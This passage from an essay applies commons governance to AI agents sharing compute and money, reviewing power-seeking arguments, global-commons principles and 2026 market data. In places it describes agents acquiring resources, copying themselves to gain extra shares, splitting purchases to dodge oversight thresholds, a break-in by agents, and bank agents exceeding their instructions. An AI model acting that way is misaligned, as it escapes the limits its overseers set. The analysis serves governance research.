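Omohundro, Bostrom, Carlsmith, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares do not discuss Ostrom, so the comparison with a commons is an inference from their arguments. Herders hold back because overgrazing would ruin a pasture they will need next year. In the Bit Universe nothing grows back, and the agent needs nothing more from the village after burning it. The general model could include a region that regrows, which the agent would harvest carefully, but only while further growth was worth more than clearing it completely, much as the sole owner of a forest might.

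Herders, like the users in the pool game, gain from an agreement, so each has a reason to accept rules that bind them all. But an agent indifferent to the village gets 8 by burning it and 4 by sparing it, and the villagers have nothing to offer that would make up that difference. This resembles the one-sided pollution that Ostrom left out of her study.

The case for graduated sanctions is also weaker, since light first penalties suit offenders in temporary difficulty. If gathering resources helps with almost any goal, the agent's motive is permanent, and it may accept a small fine and keep taking resources. A large enough penalty would still deter it, as Pierucci and colleagues argue, provided that others can enforce it. Such an agent bargains and keeps agreements only while others can resist it, and the resources it acquires may make resistance harder.

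### Whether useful things are worth pursuing

Several philosophers argue that agents won't necessarily pursue resources just because those resources would be useful. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire would help most people reach their goals, but few try to become one because the attempt takes too much time and would probably fail. An agent that wanted only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery if it stopped to build up resources.

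Gallow tests the convergence thesis on an imaginary agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Each way the world could turn out gets a score for how much Sia wants it. The scores are independent, have the same expected value, and are as likely to fall above it as below. Given any two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either, so if her only options are to gather resources or get on with the job, there is a 50% chance that she gathers resources.

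Small biases appear when Sia chooses among three or more acts. She values an act at the average score of its possible outcomes, and averages of many scores tend to lie near the middle. If the scores follow a normal distribution, her valuation of an act with one certain outcome varies twice as widely as her valuation of an act with four equally likely outcomes. The certain act is therefore more often the best option, and also more often the worst, which biases Sia toward acts that leave less to chance. In decisions with several stages, Gallow also finds biases toward keeping Sia's present desires and toward acts that give her more choices later, but none toward acquiring resources as such.

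The bias toward having more choices later restores some of the argument's force. Resources are useful mainly for what an agent does next, so one-off decisions are a poor test of whether it will gather them. In the Benson-Tilsen and Soares model, resources are what make more actions possible. Gallow replies that having more choices and having more resources go together only in some decisions. More options also take longer to consider and can make others resentful.

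Companies train agents for particular jobs, so random desires describe those agents poorly. An agent trained to make a profit will try to get money because that is its task, and predicting this doesn't require a theorem about all possible goals. Gallow's result is therefore less reassuring for commercial agents than it looks, although an agent that wants to earn money does not necessarily want unlimited amounts of it.

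*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) shows that power, under several definitions, is a convergent goal to some degree. It also proves that no such goal can rank all the options an agent might face, so in many situations the thesis does not help predict what the agent will do. *The Veto Variable* (2026) answers Gallow by treating human override as a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal, which avoids assigning probabilities to goals. If this argument succeeds, it shows that an agent has a reason to avoid being overridden, but not that it has a reason to accumulate compute.

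Other philosophers question different steps. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* examines two accounts of what it means to promote a goal and finds that neither supports a dangerous kind of convergence. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that a rational agent need not preserve its goals. An agent that may later drop a goal has less reason to acquire resources for it in advance.

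### How much an agent would have to want power

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) distinguishes three claims: that power would help agents with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if certain to get away with it, because Thorstad also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. Evidence that agents find power useful therefore does little to show that they would go to extremes to get it.

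Thorstad also points out that somebody, presumably the designers, has to choose how much the agent in the Bit Universe values each region. In the example above, they could save the village by setting w above 0.5. An agent with no concern for people would unsurprisingly treat them badly. As a further safeguard, designers could have the agent estimate the probability that people would judge an act not to be catastrophic, and rule out any act for which this probability was too low.

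Benson-Tilsen and Soares partly agree, since they recommend either giving agents the right goals or not building powerful agents that maximise a goal. They are less hopeful that designers can find the right goals, because human preferences are complicated. Thorstad replies that this is a separate claim, which their theorems do not support.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, considers whether training might accidentally produce dangerous goals. Minor accidents are common. One agent that was supposed to open chests with keys came to value the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts such cases but notes that many involve very simple systems, and that none involves a goal that comes close to being worth disempowering humanity for. A goal can be wrong without being dangerous, as with an agent that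 values green tea slightly too much. Language models also show a good understanding of morality. When Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it still refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research.

In his earlier report, Carlsmith answers this last point by arguing that an agent may understand exactly what people want and still pursue something else. What a model says in a short conversation is also weak evidence of what it would do during a long task. The break-in at Hugging Face is better evidence, and it counts against Thorstad's optimism because training did not prevent it. However, the agents had a narrow aim, which was far from gathering resources without limit.

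### What real agents would have to be like

Thorstad's main target is an argument about the permanent disempowerment of humanity. The commons template could fail well before that, for example if one agent bought most of the available compute and the others could not stop it. To show that the template would fail, its critics need to establish that real agents resemble the model's agent in their goals, position and prospects.

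The agents' goals would have to give too little weight to what others lose. They could still give it some weight, as the village example shows, but an agent that cared enough about fairness would behave more like a good neighbour. The goals would also have to extend far enough into the future for accumulating resources to be useful. An agent that only has to answer a customer within the next minute has no use for accumulated resources. Carlsmith's *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025) lists long-term motivation as a prerequisite for serious concern, along with the ability to plan and incentives that make seeking power the best choice.

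The agents would have to gain more from taking resources than they lose by doing so, even when others resist. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* likewise assumes that an AI tries to take over only if it sees a realistic chance of success. An agent is in much the same situation as Carlsmith's ordinary person if it has many equals, its operator can block its accounts, and its suppliers can refuse to serve it. Penalties may well restrain such an agent.

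Finally, additional resources would have to keep improving the agents' prospects. The agent in the Bit Universe needs only eight units of energy to fill its workshop with 1s. If there were a second village of eight bits, an agent with even a slight preference for 1s in the villages would burn only eight bits and spare the other eight.

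## The case for revised principles in large and unequal commons

Even if AI agents differ greatly from village herders, some of the herders' methods might still work for them. Environmental researchers faced a similar question in the 1990s, when they asked whether the design principles Ostrom had drawn from small, local commons could also help protect the oceans and the climate, which everyone shares.

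McGinnis and Ostrom (1996), in *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons*, gave three reasons to think that lessons from local commons are relevant to global ones. Many local and global problems are alike in substance. They also share the underlying logic of a commons dilemma. Finally, a global agreement that undermines cooperation in villages is unlikely to last, so its designers need to understand how villages cooperate.

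Stern (2011), a researcher at the US National Research Council, examined the eight principles one by one in *Design principles for global commons*. He concluded that most remain useful at a global scale, but that the list needs changes and additions.

### Six differences between local and global commons

Stern had worried about scale since the 1970s, when he ran a simulation in which participants chose between driving to work alone and joining a car pool as oil ran out. Participants in a small group could easily talk face to face, and he doubted that the results would hold among people who could not. Some studies of American energy-saving programmes supported this doubt. Community groups and town-owned utilities got better results than larger, more distant organisations with similar programmes.

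His 2011 paper lists six features that local commons tend to share and that global commons lack.

| Feature | Local commons | Global commons |
|---|---|---|
| Area | A forest or watershed | Very large regions or the whole planet |
| Number of users | Tens to a few thousand | Millions to billions |
| Awareness of damage | Users set out to take the resource | Damage is a by-product of other activities |
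| Interests and power | Users bear most of the cost of overuse | Much of the cost falls on other places and generations, and users differ in power |
| Culture and institutions | Similar | Varied |
| Learning from mistakes | Feasible | Limited |

People driving to work can't see their effect on the climate the way a herder who adds a sheep can see the grass getting shorter. Households have little direct contact with the damage. Large companies, which extract and burn most of the fuel, have strong short-term reasons to continue. Stern notes that parts of the American coal and oil industries helped stir up opposition to climate science to block limits on emissions. A global company can also escape many of the costs of a ruined resource by moving to another country or line of business.

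Learning is difficult partly because mistakes last so long. Carbon dioxide affects the climate for at least a thousand years after it is emitted. The climate is also hard to understand and is entering conditions without recent precedent, so past experience may mislead. Nobody can compare Earth with a similar planet the way villagers can compare their pasture with the next valley's.

Ostrom, Burger and colleagues (1999), in *Revisiting the Commons*, had already named six challenges of global commons. Four closely match Stern's differences: huge numbers of people, cultural diversity, rapid change and having only one planet. The fifth is that global resources affect one another, so a climate policy also affects wildlife. The sixth is that a treaty binds only the governments that agree to it, so a government can hold out for special privileges before it signs. Stern pays more attention than the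 1999 paper to power and to whether people notice the damage they do.

### What survives the change of scale

Stern then asked which of Ostrom's principles apply to global commons and what makes each difficult to put into practice. He rejected one, was unsure about another, kept six, and added four of his own.

| Principle | Does it apply? | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | No | Nobody can usefully draw a line around the atmosphere or its users |
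| Rules that fit local conditions | Possibly | Deciding which conditions matter; enforcing rules worldwide |
| Collective choice | Yes | Vast numbers; different winners and losers; difficult science |
| Monitoring | Yes | Keeping monitors independent; deciding what to measure; working across borders |
| Graduated sanctions | Yes | Those who suffer often have no authority over those responsible |
| Conflict resolution | Yes | No common political system; disputes between generations |
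| Freedom to organise | Yes | Local groups may pass costs to outsiders, or may need help |
| Nested enterprises | Yes | The same as for freedom to organise |
| *New:* invest in science | Yes | Uncertain results, which each side reads in its own favour |
| *New:* combine science with broad deliberation | Yes | Deciding when and how scientists should meet the people affected |
| *New:* plan for adaptation | Yes | Designing institutions that learn and bring new science into their rules |
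| *New:* use a variety of institutions | Yes | Finding combinations that work |

Carbon budgets show how a rule might fit a global condition. Two countries can reach the same emissions target in 2050 after emitting very different amounts along the way. Since carbon dioxide stays in the air, total emissions matter more than emissions in the final year. A budget that limits each country's total emissions over 40 years therefore fits the problem better than a target for a single year.

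Stern revises several of the six principles. Ostrom wanted most users to help make the rules, but Stern wants everyone with an interest in the resource to participate meaningfully, including those harmed by its use. Ostrom's monitors were users or answered to them. The largest users of a global resource can best measure what they take, but they have a reason to underreport it, so Stern wants monitors who are independent of them. Ostrom asked governments not to interfere with local rule-making, whereas Stern asks them to support it with knowledge and money, and sometimes to restrict it, because a town that sets its own rules may send its pollution downwind.

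These changes take some authority away from the users. The villagers could govern themselves safely because they were the ones harmed by their own mistakes. If outsiders are harmed instead, the users may agree on rules that suit them and still ruin the resource.

Sanctions also become less prominent. *Governing the Commons for two decades* (Berge and van Laerhoven, 2011), an editorial in the same journal issue, lists the seven principles that Stern finally proposed for global commons: his four additions, participation, independent monitoring and help from higher authorities. Graduated sanctions are not a separate principle, and sanctioning appears only among the tasks that institutions at different levels should share. Citing Stern in support of the commons template therefore implies a smaller role for graduated sanctions than they had in villages.

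### Treating risk as a commons

Stern extended the idea of a commons to the dangers of new technology. A technology's users gain from it, but people who do not use it bear part of the risk. He calls such a danger a common-pool hazard.

In *Generic Lessons Learned about Societal Responses to Emerging Technologies*, Stern, Wilbanks and colleagues (2009) had already explored the idea by studying genetic engineering for energy production. They observed that research on commons usually deals with what people take out of the environment, such as fish, and research on risk with what they put into it, such as radioactive waste. In both cases, private actions harm the public.

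Suppose that twenty companies each release an AI agent that has a 1 per cent chance per year of causing a serious accident. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one accident in a year is about 18 per cent. A company that withdrew its agent would lower this probability by less than one percentage point and lose all its profit from the agent. Each company may therefore keep its agent in use even if all twenty would prefer less risk.

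The users of this commons are the companies, and the agents are what they add to it. The approach therefore suits a danger that the pool game leaves out. An agent that gathers a great deal of compute, paid for by its owner, may do little damage to the supply but still become dangerous to people who never wanted compute. Stern and colleagues suggest that governments would set the objectives and developers could help control such risks, because developers usually know most about the technology and may have some influence over one another.

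They also recommend combining several kinds of rules, since someone who is good at evading one kind will find it harder to evade a mixture. A single kind can miss a new technology altogether. For example, American laws that exempt substances produced in small quantities cannot effectively control nanomaterials, whose effects do not depend on bulk.

Stern and colleagues warn that the theory may need modification to fit such cases fully, because they involve creating a public hazard rather than depleting a public good. Many of the people at risk are also outsiders, as in the one-sided pollution that Ostrom excluded from her study.

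### Extending the principles to AI agents

In 2021, David Rozas and colleagues applied Stern's differences between local and global commons to Wikipedia and to large open-source projects such as Firefox, in an article excerpted on P2P Foundation's *Design Principles for Global Commons*. They kept the differences concerning scale, divergent interests and culture, and partly kept the one concerning numbers. They dropped the two concerning damage and learning, because copying software does not use it up and online communities are good at passing on what they have learned. Damage matters again for agents that share a computer cluster, since two jobs cannot use the same processing time, but learning remains fairly easy.

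Stern did not discuss AI agents, so the judgements in the next table are extrapolated from his. They differ depending on whether one operator controls the agents' environment or many operators run agents on open networks.

| Principle | Agents in one operator's system | Agents of many operators |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Yes, through accounts and permissions | Partly; each supplier knows only its own customers |
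| Rules that fit | Yes; software can match quotas to the load | Possibly; conditions vary between suppliers |
| Collective choice | Yes, if the operator lets agents vote | Yes, but operators and outsiders need a say |
| Monitoring | Yes, if agents cannot alter the logs | Yes, but companies may underreport |
| Graduated sanctions | Yes; the operator can slow or suspend an agent | Yes, but an offender may change supplier |
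| Conflict resolution | Yes, through the operator | Yes, but disputes may cross borders |
| Freedom to organise | Yes, within the operator's limits | Yes, but agents may agree on rules that harm outsiders |
| Nested enterprises | Yes, from small teams to the whole system | Yes, but no authority covers every supplier |
| Invest in science | Yes; experiments are cheap | Yes, but companies hold much of the data |
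| Science with deliberation | Less important if outsiders face no risk | Yes; many of those affected run no agents |
| Plan for adaptation | Yes; the operator can change rules quickly | Yes, but changes need wide agreement |
| Variety of institutions | Useful as a backup | Yes, including contracts, law and reputation |

Boundaries, the one principle that Stern rejected, may be among the easiest to apply to software. Access to a computing cluster, unlike access to the atmosphere, can be controlled with secret keys. The operator can give one to each approved agent and refuse every job submitted without one.

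A key identifies an account, however, and one agent may have many accounts. Suppose ten agents share a cluster's processing time equally. One of them makes nine copies of itself, and each copy registers as a new member. The original and its copies now hold ten of the nineteen accounts and receive 53 per cent of the processing time instead of 10. Each of the other nine agents sees its share fall from 10 per cent to about 5. Villages did not have this problem because herders could not copy themselves.

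The cluster's operator can prevent agents from gaining extra shares by copying themselves if it assigns each share to the company or person behind an agent, as Törnberg does with accountability. The copies then have to split a single one-tenth share. The boundary then encloses people and companies, much as it did in a village, and it works only if they cannot easily register under false names.

A sudden influx of legitimate newcomers can also harm a commons, according to Ostrom and colleagues, because established users who feel threatened may stop enforcing their own restraint or join the race to use up the resource. Their example of rapid growth is jet skis, whose annual sales in the United States rose from about 50,000 to more than 150,000 in ten years, causing conflicts with anglers, boaters and homeowners. Companies can add agents much faster than that, so an operator may need to limit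 how quickly membership grows as well as who may join.

Monitoring on open networks would face two of the difficulties that Stern describes for the climate. If one country limits emissions, factories may move to another, and if one cloud company limits its customers, their agents may rent servers elsewhere. It is also unclear who should be held responsible. Assigning emissions to those who burn the fuel gives a very different result from assigning them to those who consume the goods. Similarly, the compute that an agent uses could count against the company that runs it or the customer who asked for the work.

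### Institutions nested in layers

Nesting partly addresses these difficulties. A team of agents might divide its own budget, the company that runs the team would set that budget, cloud suppliers would limit each company, and a public authority would supervise the suppliers. Each higher layer would deal with effects that the layer below cannot see or has no reason to care about.

Suppose suppliers investigate any customer who rents more than 25 units of compute, and an agent wants 100. It can rent 20 units from each of five suppliers without triggering an investigation. Only a body that receives reports from all five could add up the figures. This top layer is largely missing from the open economy. An international version would face the problem that Ostrom and colleagues found in treaties, because a country that profited from hosting unregulated suppliers could refuse to join.

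*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) makes nesting the main requirement for a lasting commons in AI. It covers five kinds of resources: data, compute, models, shared knowledge such as benchmarks, and energy. Crossing these with Ostrom's eight principles gives a grid of forty cells, in which the paper places ten types of institution, such as data cooperatives and public computing centres. The communities that run these institutions consist of people and organisations, not AI agents.

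No single type of institution does well on all eight principles. A data cooperative gives its members a strong voice but has no computers, while a public computing centre is easy to monitor but gives its users little say. Garrido-Merchán concludes that an institution lasts if it combines several resources, so that each part supplies what the others lack. The example is BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters that an open scientific collaboration trained on a public supercomputer. A group that shares only a finished model still depends on whoever owns the data and computers needed to make the next one.

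The conclusion is plausible, but there has been little time to test it. BLOOM appeared in 2022, whereas some of Ostrom's commons had lasted for centuries. Garrido-Merchán also describes the grid's ratings as a synthesis of the literature, not a measurement.

Garrido-Merchán finds that graduated sanctions, which are part of the commons template, are among the least developed features of existing institutions. Groups of hospitals, for instance, can train a model together without pooling their patients' records, but if one hospital sends corrupted updates, the others can only expel it. Compute is the resource for which a commons is hardest to sustain, because its owner can easily measure it and refuse access. This makes boundaries practical, but it also gives owners little need to share control.

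### Institutions for the agents themselves

Törnberg deals with AI agents directly and proposes seven principles. Agents that benefit from a collective good should contribute to it, and those who hold authority should be open to challenge. Institutions should separate tasks that call for different kinds of judgement, keep evaluators independent of one another, and reward the correction of errors. People should decide the goals and the acceptable risks, while agents choose how to pursue the goals. Finally, institutions should revise their rules as they learn how agents respond.

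The last of these principles is close to Stern's call for adaptation, and the reward for correcting errors serves some of the same purposes as his investment in science. The principle about goals departs from Ostrom, whose villagers decided what their commons was for. Törnberg reserves that decision for humans, who must answer to those it affects, and limits the agents' self-governance to methods. Under this principle, neither an agent that gathers resources nor a vote among its peers should decide how much the agent may gather.

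Törnberg also doubts that findings about people will carry over unchanged, and treats the seven principles as hypotheses to test. Researchers would place matched populations of agents under different rules and compare the results. They would measure what a population achieves separately from whether it keeps to its assigned purposes, because a rule might improve one and harm the other. Openness is a likely example, since records that help people supervise agents may also help agents coordinate without permission.

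Törnberg has built MoltJournal, a scientific journal for AI agents that applies five of the principles. It keeps a public log of decisions and records which operator and model produced each contribution. So far it illustrates the proposal without testing it.

### Few successes to learn from

Stern thinks Ostrom's principles hold well beyond the cases from which she derived them, but he admits that few global commons have been managed successfully. Ostrom and her successors could compare commons that had lasted with others that had failed, whereas Stern had to reason from the differences between local and global commons and from what a large system would need. A "yes" in his table means that a principle is relevant at a global scale, not that anyone has found it to work there.

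Evidence from commons of intermediate size is more encouraging. Ostrom and colleagues cite a comparison of the grasslands of northern China, Mongolia and southern Siberia. Russia and China had settled herders permanently on state-owned collectives, and China later divided the pasture among households. Mongolia let its herders keep their traditional group property and move between seasonal pastures. About three-quarters of the pasture in the Russian section had deteriorated, and more than a third in the Chinese section, but only about a tenth in the Mongolian one. Self-governance did well across a very large area, but the herders worked in many separate groups, so the comparison does not show that millions of users can govern a single pool.

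Ostrom and colleagues explain another advantage of separate groups. When many communities try out rules in parallel, each is still as likely to make a bad mistake, but they are much less likely to all make one at once. If ten communities each have an independent 20 per cent chance of choosing disastrous rules, the chance that all ten do so is about one in ten million, compared with 20 per cent if they all adopt the same rules. Populations of AI agents could spread the risk in this way only if they did not all run on the same model.

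The shortage of cases is easier to fix for AI agents than for the climate, at least within one operator's system. Researchers can run the same agents under hundreds of different rules, and the collapse of a simulated fishery does very little harm. They cannot safely run such a trial with an agent that already controls a large share of the world's compute, and people might not get a second chance to correct the rules that let it gain that control.

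## Whether compute, money and influence are shared pools

An agent that wants a large share of the world's compute normally has to buy or rent it, whereas a herder could lead another sheep onto the common pasture without paying. If the owner of a resource can refuse anyone who doesn't pay, its users have much less need to watch and fine one another the way villagers sharing a pasture did.

Three tests show how closely a resource resembles a pasture or a fishery: whether someone can feasibly keep others out, whether one party's use leaves less for the rest, and whether there is a stock that overuse can destroy. McKean classifies goods by the first two. The third matters because it determines how long the damage lasts. An overfished lake may never recover, but a car park has no stock to destroy, so one that fills up during the day is empty again the next morning. Scarcity alone does not make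 a resource a shared pool, since a loaf of bread is a private good even in a famine.

### Compute as private property

As governments were beginning to regulate AI by how much compute developers used, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) explained why chips are easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. Large clusters are hard to hide. One with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and a data centre can cover several football fields. Chips are also easy to count, and engineers can measure how many operations each one performs per second.

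Whoever possesses a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by disconnecting it from the network. Hackers may break in, but the owner can expel them after discovering the intrusion. While one user occupies a chip's processing capacity, nobody else can use that capacity. Sastry and colleagues therefore concluded that compute has the key attributes of a private good.

Data and algorithms are different, because anyone can copy them almost for free after publication. In the 1970s the American government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, a method of encryption. An agent that downloads a public dataset leaves no less for others, though it still needs compute to use the data.

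Governments find it harder to keep chips out of a whole country than owners do to keep strangers off their own machines. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reported in a September 2026 *Data Insights* entry that it had found trade records consistent with the smuggling of more than $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia. But smuggled chips are still private property, which governments struggle to trace but whose owners can lock other users out.

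Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Many other companies rent compute. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a market in which customers rent chips by the hour or sign contracts for up to five years. AI laboratories dominate the longest contracts, which can cover 24,000 chips or more. During the shortage of early 2026, some renters sublet parts of their clusters.

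### The shortage of 2026

AI agents' demand for compute exceeded supply in the first months of 2026. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* reports that OpenAI decided to close its video app Sora, partly to free up compute, and that the coding service GitHub Copilot introduced new usage limits. Over the 90 days to 8 April, the service that lets other companies' software use Anthropic's Claude models was available 98.95 per cent of the time, which means about 23 hours of downtime. Established cloud providers usually achieve 99.99 per cent, which would mean 13 minutes over the same period.

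Rental prices rose sharply. In the table, the contract prices come from SemiAnalysis, the spot prices from The Decoder, and the changes since January from Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

| Nvidia chip | Period | Change in rental price per hour |
|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract | October 2025 to March 2026 | $1.70 to $2.35 (up 38%) |
| Blackwell generation, spot market | Two months to April 2026 | $2.75 to $4.08 (up 48%) |
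| H200 | January to October 2026 | Up 160% |
| B200 | January to October 2026 | Up 120% |
| H100 | January to October 2026 | Up 35% |

Even the A100, a six-year-old chip, cost more to rent in October than in January. Unlike a fishing ground, which heavy fishing can make worthless, these chips still had value after years of heavy use.

A shortage of compute does not make it a common-pool resource, because every hour on every chip still has an owner who can charge for it. If a new agent's purchases raise the price by 20 cents an hour, other customers who together rent 1,000 hours pay $200 more, and the suppliers receive that $200. Economists call an effect that works only through prices a pecuniary externality. It may be very unwelcome to the customers, but it transfers their money to the suppliers. By contrast, when an extra boat crowds a fishing ground, the other crews spend longer at sea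 for the same catch, and nobody gains the hours they lose.

When fish become scarce and expensive, more boats put to sea and the stock shrinks further, whereas high chip prices give suppliers the money and motive to add more chips. According to Constellation Research's *Nebius’ Q2 revenue boom*, Nebius, which rents out AI chips, expected customers to pay it more than $9 billion in advance during 2026, covering about half of its capital spending.

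Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or doubled about every nine months. At that rate, someone who bought every new chip in one quarter would find twice as much new computing power on sale nine months later. Newer chips also run agents more efficiently. In November, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold.

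Demand may be growing faster still. In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the capacity to run a model of a given size was growing about 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold, although the demand figure is very uncertain. If both rates continued, the ratio of demand to capacity would almost triple each year at constant prices, but prices would rise or providers would ration compute.

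New supply also takes time. The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* reports that the research firm TrendForce expects memory chips, which AI processors need, to remain scarce through 2027. Buyers may therefore compete for an almost fixed quantity of compute for months at a time, and new factories will open too late to help an agent with a deadline next week.

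### Quotas and crowded clusters

Compute becomes a shared pool when an owner lets a group use it without charging each member for what they take. For example, a company might give ten agents a single quota, or a university might open a cluster to all its researchers. The owner can still keep outsiders out, but whatever one member uses is unavailable to the others.

A flat-fee subscription works in much the same way. Once customers have paid, another hour of an agent's work costs them nothing, though it may slow the service for everyone else. In early 2026, providers responded with measures that didn't rely on customers to monitor one another, mainly by dividing the pool into individual portions. The Decoder reports that OpenAI began charging business customers of its coding tool by the token, the small unit of text that a model processes. Windsurf, another coding tool, introduced daily and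 weekly quotas, and Anthropic temporarily doubled its allowances at off-peak hours to spread the load. *Rising AI demand sees supplies dwindle and costs rise* (Chivers, 2026) notes that Anthropic also planned to charge some business customers a flat fee plus the cost of the compute they used. The heaviest users' bills might triple.

A charge can remove the incentive to overuse a pool even if the users never reach an agreement. In the pool game with eight users, when total effort is at its best level, one more unit reduces the other seven users' combined earnings by about 7.9. If an owner charged 7.875 for each unit, users who considered only their own earnings would each put in 4.5 units, which is the best amount. To collect the charge, the owner has to meter each user and shut out anyone who refuses to pay, which is easy on a computer cluster but was hard on a pasture.

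Without a charge or a quota, heavy use of a computing cluster causes crowding. In the simplest model of a queue, jobs arrive at random and take varying lengths of time. If a cluster can finish 100 jobs an hour and 80 arrive, the average job takes 1/(100 − 80) of an hour, or 3 minutes, including the wait. If 95 arrive, it takes 1/(100 − 95) of an hour, or 12 minutes. So with 19 per cent more jobs, everyone's jobs take four times as long on average. When users go back to sending 80 jobs an hour, the average soon returns to 3 minutes.

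Graduated sanctions suit a resource that recovers so quickly. If a warning fails, the group puts up with slow service until the operator imposes a heavier penalty. In Rehm's simulated lake, if the agents had caught every fish in a single round, none would have been left to breed, and no later penalty could have restored the population.

A fixed allowance of processing time, such as an annual budget, does not renew until the period ends. If a research project has 10,000 hours for the year and one agent uses 6,000 of them in January, the others have 4,000 left for the rest of the year.

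### What agents can hold and spend

Money in an account is a private good. The bank stops other people from using it, and a dollar the account holder spends is no longer available to anyone else. There is also no common stock of money that shrinks when one agent saves.

Several companies now give agents access to such accounts. Ant International, a payments company, introduced one that agents can use to move a business's money under set permissions, according to the payments news site PYMNTS in *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026). With Circle's *Agent Wallets*, an agent can hold, spend, trade and earn USDC, a digital currency that tracks the dollar. The user sets a spending policy and keeps custody of the funds, and the agent never sees the cryptographic keys. Coinbase's version lets users cap the total for a session and the size of each transaction, according to PYMNTS's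 *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents*.

OpenAI has been more cautious. Its agents can fill a shopping basket, but the user must approve every purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI has also agreed to connect its agents to Visa's payment system, with spending caps and limits on where an agent may shop. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reports that coding agents may eventually use the system to buy compute. An agent with a budget could then buy processing time without asking a person to order it.

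A person or a company is behind each of these accounts. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) notes that under American law agents cannot bear legal responsibility when something goes wrong. An agent that makes money therefore usually does so for an owner, who can withdraw the agent's permission to spend it.

Exclusion works less well when customers give agents their passwords, because the bank may be unable to tell the agent from the customer. TechRadar's *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts* describes steps by JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley to restrict agents, after banks found some that seemed to do more than customers had asked. There was no evidence that anyone had lost money. The banks faced a problem of authorisation, which better identification could solve, rather than overuse of a shared pool of money.

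### Shared budgets and treasuries

Money becomes a pool when several agents can spend from one account. Suppose five agents share a monthly budget of $1,000. Each has $200 of urgent work, which produces $3 of value per dollar spent, and less useful work, which produces 50 cents per dollar. If all five do only their urgent work, the budget produces $3,000 of value. An agent that spends $600 before the others spend anything produces $800 of value, more than the $600 it would have produced by stopping at $200. But the remaining $400 pays for the urgent work of only two other agents, so the total falls to $2,000.

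The company can end this dilemma by giving each agent its own limit of $200. The payment software then blocks any spending above that limit, and nobody has to hold a vote or impose a fine. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) makes the related argument that agents which spend for a company do not need money of their own.

Because needs vary from month to month, separate limits can leave money with agents that don't need it. If one agent has no urgent work in March and another has twice the usual amount, $200 goes unspent while work worth $600 goes undone. A shared budget lets the busier agent use that money. To keep this flexibility, a company could let agents pass on their unused allowances, or it could keep the pool and have the agents monitor one another's spending. Monitoring would be easy because every payment leaves a record.

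A treasury that earns interest comes closest to a fishery. Suppose a group of agents can draw on a fund of $1 million that earns 5 per cent a year. The fund lasts indefinitely if together they withdraw $50,000 at the end of each year, but runs out in the fifteenth year if they withdraw $100,000. The capital corresponds to the fish stock and the interest to the sustainable catch, so each agent that takes extra reduces what all of them can take later. Limits on withdrawals, with graduated sanctions for agents that exceed them, would make sense here.

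### Auctions for agents

When several agents want the same private good, its owner can sell it to them. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind discuss how markets might work if agents trade faster than people can supervise. They use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which agents deal with one another. People might design such an economy or let it emerge by accident, and it might be well insulated from the human economy or closely connected to it. They think the world is heading for an accidental and closely connected one, and they fear a repeat of the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading apparently set off a sudden fall in share prices, with wider consequences.

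One proposal for sharing resources adapts an idea from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user receives the same amount of a virtual currency, and the users' agents bid for computing power, datasets, specialised tools or a place at the front of the queue. Prices rise with demand. The result is fair by Dworkin's "envy test" if no user prefers another user's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

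Suppose Ana and Ben each have 100 credits, and a cluster offers ten hours by day and ten by night. Ana values a day hour at 3 and a night hour at 1, while Ben values them at 1 and 2. If every hour costs 10 credits, Ana's agent buys all the day hours and Ben's agent buys all the night hours. Ana's hours are worth 30 to her, compared with 20 if the two had split everything equally. Ben's are worth 20 to him, compared with 15, and neither would want to swap hours with the other.

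The result depends on how many credits each user starts with. If Ana had 700 credits and Ben still had 100, prices would rise to 60 for a day hour and 20 for a night hour. Ana's agent would buy all the day hours and half of the night hours. Ben would value his own five hours at 10 and Ana's fifteen at 20, so the auction would fail the envy test, even though nobody had broken a rule or overloaded the cluster. A market can therefore prevent overuse while letting a rich agent acquire as much as it can pay for.

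Equal credits would help, but only if agents could not easily buy more with ordinary money. Tomašev and colleagues want regulators to oversee exchange between credits and money, partly for this reason and partly to contain crashes. They also see problems that equal credits would not solve. A more capable agent may bid more cleverly or get more out of the same hour of compute, and people without an agent are not represented in the auction. Running agents also emits carbon into the atmosphere, which remains a shared pool even though the chips are private. These emissions harm people outside the auction unless the price includes the damage.

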